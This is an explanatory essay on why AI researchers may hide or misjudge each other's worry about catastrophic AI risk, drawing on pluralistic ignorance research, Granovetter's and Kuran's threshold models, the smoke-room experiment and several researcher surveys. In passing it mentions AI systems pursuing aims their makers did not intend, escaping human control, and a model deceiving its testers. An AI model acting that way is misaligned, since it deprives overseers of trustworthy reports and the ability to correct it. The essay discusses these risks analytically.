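# Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers about catastrophic risk

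## The difference between what researchers believe, say and think others believe

AI researchers disagree about whether the systems they build could cause a catastrophe, and some have said less in public about the danger than they thought in private. Colleagues, journalists and government panels may therefore assume these researchers are less worried than they are. Psychologists and sociologists have studied similar misreadings for about a century, and they did so in student fraternities and prisons long before anyone looked for them in AI laboratories.

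Ruth, an invented example, trains language models at a large company and privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She has never said so at work, and because nobody else on her team brings the subject up, she concludes that they aren't worried. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 10% was also the median answer in a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked about human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power.

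Ruth's 10% is a private belief. She has not yet stated it publicly, where "publicly" includes in a team meeting as well as in a newspaper. Her belief that her colleagues are unworried is a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe. She could be right about the risk and wrong about her colleagues, or the reverse. Her 10% may be far too high, and she would still be hiding it. Her colleagues may be as relaxed as they look, in which case she has read them correctly.

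### Names for the gaps

Ruth is probably self-censoring, which means withholding a view because one expects stating it to have bad consequences. Scholars define the term differently. A 2005 definition by Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan, quoted by Heterodox Academy, applies only where the speaker thinks her audience disagrees with her. That fits Ruth, but it would exclude somebody who keeps quiet among colleagues she knows to be worried because her employer might object. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, counts only voluntary silence, which excludes a person who reasonably expects to lose her career by speaking. An outsider cannot tell her silence from the voluntary kind, and the definition given first covers both. The expected consequences need not be real. One of Elford's examples is a student who hides his politics because he has good reason to believe a false rumour that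 professors mark people down for certain opinions.

If a colleague asked Ruth outright and she laughed and called the whole idea science fiction, she would be misrepresenting her view, not just keeping quiet about it. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification, which a passage quoted in Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* defines as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. A private preference is the one a person would express without social pressure. A probability isn't strictly a preference, and Kuran has a companion term, knowledge falsification, for misrepresenting what one knows. Preference falsification can also be used more loosely to mean stating, under social pressure, any view one does not hold. This looser usage covers both Ruth's answer and an insincere vote against slowing AI development.

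People can also overstate how much risk they believe there is. A member of a safety team might privately put the chance of catastrophe at 1% but say 10% because her teammates expect it, or because making a product sound dangerous also makes it sound powerful. In an interview that SMARTmania describes, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited people to be suspicious of what she says about marketing, because the lab pays her.

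Suppose all nine people on Ruth's team privately say 10%, and each thinks the other eight are relaxed. The team is then in a state of pluralistic ignorance, which means that many members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly believe that few others in the group share it. Miller (2023) points out in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, a review of the research, that only a group can be in this state, since Ruth alone could only be mistaken about her colleagues. He also quotes an old formula from Katz and Schanck, "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes", which is too strong for most real groups because they contain some believers.

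An open secret can produce much the same silence from a different cause. Insiders know that a view is common among them, but outsiders do not see it. The insiders have a norm against acknowledging what they know, and they don't acknowledge the norm either. The philosopher Sam Berstler, in *The Structure of Open Secrets*, contrasts this with a family that keeps divisive politics out of its holiday gatherings. Everyone at the table finds the president's immigration policy appalling, but they stay silent because each thinks the rest of the family disagrees.

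Berstler's definition of an open secret is stricter than everyday usage. Among other conditions, the secret has to be true. "AI may kill us" therefore can't count as an open secret until somebody has settled whether it is true, but "many of us are worried" can, because ordinary evidence about people is enough to establish it.

Something close to this happened at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that one employee wrote in a staff chat that this was "what we've all been saying", and another that Coxon "took the group chat public". These employees plainly did not think they were alone, and they had been discussing the issue with each other. Berstler's norm of non-acknowledgement therefore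 seems to have been absent, at least in that chat, leaving only the gap between insiders and outsiders. We can't tell from a few messages how many people at the company agreed with them.

For something to be common knowledge, everyone must know it, know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who all know that their instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only student who knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. On Ruth's team, an emailed poll result could correct everyone's guess and still leave each person wondering whether the others had read it, while a remark in a meeting would remove that doubt.

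| Term | Private belief | Public statement | Second-order belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship | A person holds a view | She withholds it because of the expected cost | Can be anything |
| Preference falsification | A person holds a view | She states a different one under social pressure | Can be anything |
| Pluralistic ignorance | Many in the group hold the view | Little sign of it | Members wrongly think that few share it |
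| Open secret | Many in the group hold the view | Little sign of it to outsiders | Insiders know that many share it |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows the thing | Usually open, though it need not be | Everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on |

### What it takes to show pluralistic ignorance

The claim that AI researchers are in pluralistic ignorance about catastrophic risk requires evidence of three things about the same group: many members privately hold a view, their public behaviour hides it, and measurements show that they misjudge one another's views.

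Evidence of what researchers privately believe has to come from a setting where they can speak candidly at little risk, such as an anonymous survey. Their public behaviour, meaning the talks, papers, meetings and posts that colleagues can see, hides those beliefs if someone relying on it alone would guess them wrongly. This can happen without anyone lying, because a few unrepresentative people who do most of the talking can skew the guess in either direction. Miller cites a 1972 study by Korte in which students at Vassar College thought their peers were more liberal than they really were, an error Korte attributed to a vocal minority. Researchers in a field could overestimate their colleagues' alarm in the same way.

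The error about others is the easiest part to assume without measuring. Miller defines it as a difference between averages. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 out of 100 researchers are worried, and all 100 guess how many are. If the average guess is 25, the group underestimates by 35, which is what pluralistic ignorance about worry would look like. Individual errors alone don't guarantee such a gap. If the 60 worried researchers guess 80 and the other 40 guess 30, everyone is wrong, yet the average guess is exactly 60. Psychologists call that pattern false consensus, the tendency to suppose that other people think as one does, and here its errors cancel out across the group. The two can also occur together. If the worried researchers guess 35 and the others guess 10, the average is again 25, and each group's guess still leans towards its own view.

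Miller also stresses that a group in pluralistic ignorance is confidently mistaken about itself, not unsure. A researcher who has no idea what her colleagues think isn't an example of it, so a good questionnaire would include a "don't know" option. Private answers and guesses about colleagues also have to come from the same period. If the private answers were from December 2024 and the guesses were from the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation, a gap between them might result from people changing their minds.

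Evidence often covers only part of this difference. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. If the study holds up, it is evidence of self-censorship, though a "safety concern" in a meeting need not be about catastrophe. Self-censorship alone would not show that the workers misjudged their colleagues' views, which they may have guessed correctly.

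### Whose views

The term "AI researcher" covers academics, researchers who build the largest models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and safety specialists, who study how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Safety specialists work in universities, companies and non-profit groups, so the categories overlap. A survey that reaches one category may still miss most of another.

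Safety specialists, company researchers and academics can be expected to give different answers for reasons other than candour. Many safety specialists chose the work because they were already worried. Company researchers see models before the public does, but their salaries, and often their shares, depend on those models. Academics have less to fear from AI companies and more to fear from the reviewers of their papers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Perhaps learning the arguments makes people worry, or perhaps worried people seek out the arguments. The correlation fits either explanation, and probably both are partly true.

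The interviews in which Phuong appeared come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that published conversations with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges in its notes that it approached people through its contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety staff are over-represented. With participants selected this way, the interviews can establish that serious worry exists inside the companies, but not that it is typical there.

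Whether someone misperceives what others believe can also depend on which group is meant. Ruth may be wrong about AI researchers in general but right about the eight people she sits with. If a survey asks her about the field and she answers with her own team in mind, her answer will look like an error even though it is accurate for her team.

### What the worry is about

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the part of it that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Coxon explained the worry about losing control in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), saying that AI systems are improving very fast and researchers don't yet know how to control them safely. Business Today's *AI doomsday fears return* reports that OpenAI's chief executive,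 Sam Altman, has named another danger, that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. By the definitions above, this would be a catastrophic risk only if it caused mass death or left humanity permanently unable to change course.

Much of the worry is about AI systems that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Yet in Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he describes the risk from the company's present models as minimal. He fears superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising from AI systems that build ever better successors. A researcher can therefore truthfully call today's models safe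 and still fear a disaster from later ones. Someone who hears only that today's models are safe will misjudge the researcher's views, even though the researcher did not mean to hide anything.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance, with Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, who puts it at effectively zero. Because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, the estimates rest on a chain of judgements about how soon machines will outdo people at most things, if ever, whether such machines would pursue aims their makers did not intend, and whether people would notice in time and still be able to switch them off. Moderate differences on each of these questions can produce very different estimates. Experts may also have different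 outcomes or deadlines in mind when they give a number.

### Other reasons for saying nothing

From outside, Ruth's silence looks the same as that of colleagues who have nothing to hide. Elford reports a distinction by the philosopher J. P. Messina that helps in sorting them: self-censorship comes from fear of personal cost, while self-restraint comes from a sincere judgement that the words would be out of place. Some silence involves neither. A quiet researcher may be quiet for any of these reasons:

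- She has no settled opinion. Plenty of people who train models for a living have never tried to put a number on catastrophe, and some may feel that they know too little about the arguments to say anything worth hearing.
- The subject doesn't interest her, or doesn't come up. Berstler makes the point that a group may leave something unsaid simply because it has no need to discuss it, and a team fixing a data pipeline seldom needs to discuss extinction.
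- She has promised confidentiality. This usually covers facts about unreleased models and not her general opinion, but if those facts are what worries her, she can state a figure and not defend it. Someone who would keep the promise anyway is showing restraint. Someone who keeps it only because she fears a lawsuit is closer to self-censorship.
- She fears spreading dangerous information. A person who has found a way to get a model to help with a biological weapon has a good reason not to describe it to a conference hall, however alarmed she is.

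Private questioning can separate some of these reasons for silence. An anonymous survey removes most of the personal risk of answering, so it can help distinguish researchers who censor themselves at work from those who have no opinion. It is much less useful for identifying those who are protecting secrets or dangerous details, because they would withhold these from a questionnaire too. People can also ignore a survey for as many reasons as they can keep quiet in a meeting, and only about a tenth of those AI Impacts approached replied.

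## How silence can hide a shared worry

When Ruth says nothing in a team meeting, she also withholds evidence that her colleagues could have used. Daniel, another invented researcher, shares her worry and has been wondering whether to raise it. Nobody mentions catastrophe, so he concludes that the others are calm, though nobody has lied to him. He now expects more ridicule for a remark about extinction than he did before the meeting, so he keeps quiet too, and the next worried person has one more silent colleague to interpret.

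Daniel is most likely to go wrong when he infers from his colleagues' silence that they are calm. Suppose he begins by thinking that a colleague is as likely to be worried as not, and that calm colleagues never raise the subject. If worried colleagues speak up only 10% of the time, one colleague's silence is weak evidence of calm, and his estimate of the chance that she is worried should fall from 50% to about 47%. If he assumes that worried colleagues speak up 80% of the time, his estimate falls to about 17%. Daniel knows how much the fear of embarrassment holds him back, but he mistakenly assumes that it holds the others back less.

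### When a person speaks

In a simple model, a person speaks when the value of speaking exceeds the harm she expects from it, and that expected harm falls as she sees more people speak. For example, speaking might be worth 5 to Ruth, in made-up units. She expects 10 units of harm if she speaks first, and 2 fewer for each colleague who has already spoken. She stays silent after two colleagues have spoken, when the expected harm is 6, but speaks after three, when it is 4. Her threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will, is three.

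A person's threshold depends on more than how worried they are. Ruth's would fall if she became more worried, because speaking would be more valuable to her, but it would also fall if she had a secure job, some savings or less fear of criticism. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% can therefore have very different thresholds. The rule also leaves out the possibility that the value of speaking falls along with the cost as more people speak. The twentieth warning probably adds less than the first, and some worried people will decide that others are already dealing with the problem.

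*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) works out what happens when people watch one another and each has a different threshold, meaning the number of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined.

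Granovetter then replaces the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2, and leaves the other 99 people unchanged. The same person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join just one rioter, so the riot ends there. He suggests that newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals, and the altered one as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker.

The same model can be applied to 100 AI researchers who all privately believe that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. With the original thresholds, all of them eventually speak, and outsiders conclude that the profession is alarmed. With the one altered threshold, only one researcher speaks, and outsiders see her as an eccentric among 99 calm experts. Granovetter's warning that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes" also applies when many researchers speak out. The person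 with threshold 99 speaks only after everybody else has, so her statement reveals little about how strongly she feels.

The same reasoning works for any spread of thresholds. Let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r(t)* be the share who have acted by time *t*. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

If 60% of people have acted so far, the share who will have acted by the next round is the share with thresholds of 60% or less. The process stops when these two shares are equal (*F(r) = r*), because everyone still holding out needs to see more people act first. Granovetter modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he gradually widened the curve without changing the average, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

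Luck can matter just as much. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, about 37% of them will have nobody willing to start. Another 14% will have one starter and nobody willing to join a lone rioter. So about half of these crowds will produce one rioter or none. In the same way, two laboratories could hire from the same pool of graduates and end up with opposite reputations for candour, even if neither had encouraged or discouraged it.

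People also pay more attention to some colleagues than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. He has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts each friend double. To him the crowd looks like 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. Ruth's eight teammates could similarly keep her quiet even as more people in her field spoke up, or get her to speak when most of the field was quiet.

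All of this can happen even when everyone is right about what other people think. People who share an open secret may also wait for others to join them before speaking to outsiders. Pluralistic ignorance makes the wait longer, because Daniel overestimates how many colleagues would disapprove and so needs to see more of them speak before he does.

### A room full of smoke and a campus full of drinkers

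In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room, then piped smoke in through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care, 10% did. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real participants, and five of the groups reported nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it about 98% of the time. Only three of the eight groups did, which is a very large difference, though the sample is small.

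It is less certain why the students stayed. They may have been alarmed but afraid to show it, each mistaking the others' composure for real calm. But Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, notes that Latané and Darley thought it more likely that people who see others relaxed don't interpret the smoke as dangerous. Participants who stayed reportedly said it probably wasn't smoke.

The two explanations have different consequences for AI researchers. If people are hiding their alarm, a private questionnaire should reveal it. If seeing their colleagues stay calm has made them stop worrying, the questionnaire won't reveal any alarm, although the group may still be reacting too slowly. The students who thought it wasn't smoke were right, because the experimenters had made it artificially. The study is therefore evidence about how people treat an ambiguous sign of danger, but it doesn't show how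 often such signs are real.

A study of drinking at Princeton University comes closer to life in a research field, because it concerned a standing opinion among people who saw one another every day. Deborah Prentice published it in 1993 with Dale Miller, who also wrote the review of pluralistic ignorance, under the title *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. They asked undergraduates how comfortable they were with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On an 11-point scale, the students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 on average and the average student's at about 7.0. They were themselves the group whose average they were guessing, so as a group they had overestimated it. At parties they could see each other drink, but not each other's misgivings.

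Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester and found that the men's own attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly believed was the norm, while the women's did not. A mistaken belief about the norm can therefore become partly accurate if it lasts long enough, and a late survey of private opinion may miss worries that people once had.

Correcting the misreading can change what people do. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, assigned new students to discuss either pluralistic ignorance or how to make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, those who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less than the others. The study relied on self-reports, and drinking less at a party is very different from contradicting an employer. Still, we would expect this result if some of the pressure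 to drink came from students' mistaken beliefs about their peers.

### Why sudden shifts are hard to predict

Kuran, who coined the term preference falsification, used thresholds to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. His 1991 article *Now Out of Never* describes a citizen who dislikes the government and weighs the danger of opposing it openly against the discomfort of pretending to support it. The danger shrinks as the opposition grows. Her threshold is the size of opposition at which pretending becomes worse than opposing the government openly.

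He illustrates this with ten people whose thresholds, as percentages of the population, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. At first one person opposes the government, and that 10% isn't enough for anybody else to join. Then one of the people with a threshold of 20 has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and her threshold drops to 10. She joins, which brings the opposition to 20%. The others then join one at a time until nine of the ten are in open revolt, although nobody's opinion but hers has changed.

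An observer would need to know people's thresholds to predict this, but people who hide their opinions hide their thresholds too. They may not know their own, because they have never been in the situation. A pollster who correctly measured average discontent in this society would still have had no reason to expect a revolution that week. Kuran cites a survey carried out a few months after the Berlin Wall fell in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

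Such a shift looks inevitable afterward, partly because people now talk freely about their old grievances. Some people who had been content also claim they were always dissidents, because that is now the safe thing to say. A burst of warnings about AI could likewise come from both researchers who had worried for years and others who had only just noticed that worry was respectable. The warnings of 2026 may be a cascade of this kind, or many people may have reacted separately to the same events. Conversely, on a team where everybody talks about doom, a researcher who privately thinks the danger is tiny may wait for somebody else to say so first.

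The citizens Kuran described had more to fear than AI researchers do. AI researchers can at least answer a survey without worrying that it came from the secret police.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* applied the smoke experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of such systems. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* included a notice of the essay.

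Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people to leave by creating common knowledge, so nobody looks foolish for going. He thinks an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he can't remember any alarm that turned out to be for a real fire. Yet people walk out when the alarm rings and sit still when they see smoke. In his view, people who hesitate in the smoke think they doubt the fire, when they are actually afraid of being the only one to stand up.

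Some researchers had said that it was too early to work on the dangers of AGI and that they would start when it was closer. Yudkowsky thinks they are waiting for an alarm that will never ring, because any sign short of AGI itself will be open to argument. When a program beats the world's best Go players, for instance, somebody can always reply that Go was easier than people had thought. He also doubts that experts would recognise the last few years before a breakthrough. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. By Yudkowsky's account, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he was in charge of one.

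Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off and two stayed quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two panellists offered tentative answers. He took this as a sign that the panel had earlier sounded confident for the audience's benefit. Perhaps so, but thoughtful people also go quiet when asked a hard question in public, and he credits the panel with knowing how difficult such forecasts are. The story is better evidence of overconfidence than of hidden worry, since the views of the two who first stayed quiet are unknown.

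Yudkowsky offers readers a way to examine their own hesitation. He asks someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, but doesn't feel sure enough to act on it, to imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If she would then act without hesitation, Yudkowsky says, her uncertainty was never about the date. Ruth could try this, but the result would be hard to interpret, because learning that everyone had reached the same 50% estimate could reasonably make her surer of it.

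Grace accepts that shame makes people less cautious but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms often fail to help people overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in the smoky room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks concern usually builds in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Her example is recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together genetic material from different sources. A few scientists worried about certain experiments, others opposed them, and concern grew until it led to the Asilomar conference, without any single event that convinced everybody.

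Granovetter's arithmetic shows how small steps could be enough. In the altered square, only one person riots, but if every threshold above zero drops by one, two people will follow the first and all 100 end up joining. A published survey might have this effect, because a researcher can cite it without risking her reputation by talking about her own fear. Grace seems to me to have the stronger argument, since researchers have gone on to issue public warnings without any event that settled the matter for everybody. Small steps can still stall, though, if there is a gap in the thresholds, as there is in the altered square.

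### Whether there is any smoke

The students in Latané and Darley's experiment could all see the smoke, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether there are any signs of danger. One may see a model that deceives its testers as an early sign of disaster, while another sees an ordinary engineering fault. If the second researcher says she isn't worried, she may mean it. Yudkowsky concedes that the evidence will always be arguable and uses this to explain why no event will serve as an alarm. But this also weakens the comparison with the experiment, because the more arguable the evidence is, the less reason we have to think a calm colleague is pretending.

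The danger in the room also seemed immediate, and a student who left would have lost only a few minutes. A researcher who expects trouble in twenty years might sensibly wait to learn more before giving up a career. Yudkowsky's reply, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. But that example assumes the aliens are certain to come, while researchers disagree about whether the danger from AI will arrive. The reply works better against a researcher who believes the danger is substantial and still says nothing, since speaking honestly in a meeting is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

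The students also had only minutes to make sense of the smoke, whereas AI researchers have had years to argue, read each other's papers and change their minds. The extra time gives researchers more chances to correct misreadings of each other's views, but it also lets silence become a habit.

Latané and Darley could tell that the presence of others suppressed students' reactions to smoke because they had also tested students alone, and 75% of those students reported it. Without that comparison, a group's silence could have meant that its members didn't mind the smoke. For AI researchers, the closest equivalent to being tested alone is an anonymous survey. If researchers sound as calm in anonymous surveys as they do in meetings, the simplest explanation is that they aren't worried.

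## What researchers report in surveys

In anonymous surveys, many AI researchers express concern about catastrophic risk. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues about the future of their field since 2016, and in its latest survey about half of those who answered put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. Yet when a team at University College London asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk. People can therefore cite survey results to argue either that the field is frightened or that it is more concerned with other things.

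### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. It asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median probability was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and again found a median of 5% for the worst outcome, though its report *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another team had got 2% with a similar question.

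For its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues instead of two and got 2,778 respondents, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked some of them more bluntly how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which later tested 241 language models on the same question, reports that 1,321 people answered it. The median on most of the survey's extinction questions was still 5%.

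AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

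The median doubled in fourteen months, but worry probably rose by much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of the answers are 10% or higher. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% across three wordings combined. The two surveys also used different samples.

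Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland also obtained probabilities above 10%, but for a much wider class of outcomes. In late 2025 they had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds by the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. One of the 18 was AI systems with dangerous capabilities. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel's estimate for that risk stayed above 10% even if people took cost-effective precautions.

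The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so an outcome could meet this definition with far fewer than a million deaths. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Anonymity protected the panellists from pressure to conform, but they read each other's arguments before giving their final answers, so those answers are a poorer record of what they privately thought beforehand.

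### Asking for the greatest worry

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the London survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020. The questionnaire, open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, did not ask for probabilities. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started it. About 5% finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses.

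The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three labels for each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Roughly 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. That share is small, but the answers varied so much that no category was large.

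The 3.4% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team categorized answers. It had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives a total of at most 12%, or less if some answers carried several labels. The share of people whose main worry is catastrophe is below 12%, because some of the alignment answers are about ordinary decisions made with unreliable software, but it is probably above 3.4%.

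O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

### Asking whether researchers should be concerned

For the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and asked whether they agreed or disagreed with nine statements. Of the 111 who responded, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78%), and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated". Since these percentages add up to 120, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

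These people were not necessarily confused. Someone can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of plane crashes and still want aircraft designers to worry about crashes.

Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, so they cannot account for the result. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, academics averaged 3.95 on the statement that researchers should be concerned, and people in industry averaged 3.71. Both groups also leaned slightly towards agreeing that the risks are overstated, averaging 3.27 and 3.57 respectively.

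*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted their field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the questionnaire described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so researchers could easily agree without ever having thought about extinction.

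### How one person could give all these answers

| Survey | Date of answers | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
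| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Published in 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 experts, not all of them researchers | Probability of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

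Ruth's answers could appear in every row of this table. She puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 10%. Asked to name one worry, she writes "misinformation", because it is already happening and her parents keep sending her faked videos. She agrees that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. She might also think there is a 15% chance that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost the world $100 billion by 2030, without expecting them to kill anyone.

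Real respondents have given similar combinations of answers. In the AI Impacts survey with the 10% median, Portfolio reports, 83% thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

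A smaller, more recent poll by the news outlet Cybernews found the same mixture of concern and optimism. It surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Nearly half nevertheless expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use it.

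Ruth's answers are compatible, but there is some tension between them. If she really believes there is a 10% chance that humanity will lose everything, we might expect her to worry about that more than about faked videos. She may think it is decades away or beyond her control, or she may have written 10% only because the form required a number.

### Who asks and who answers

O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint about the AI Impacts surveys. They argue that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

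In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies to criticism of its questions by noting that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two differently worded questions about something like extinction. Of the four wordings used, three had a median answer of 5% and one had a median of 10%, so the result doesn't depend on a single wording. This is a good answer to the charge of loaded wording but a weaker one to the London team, because all four wordings ask for a probability and can't show what people would have brought up unprompted. The London survey's open question can show that, but it records only one main worry from each person.

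Each team chose a question that suited its own interests. AI Impacts asks about extinction, while O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones. Field ran the survey while on a fellowship in Cambridge and recruited most of the safety researchers from the same programme. This does not make the answers dishonest. Respondents who thought AI Impacts' question was silly could write 0%, and at least a quarter of all respondents to that question wrote 1% or less.

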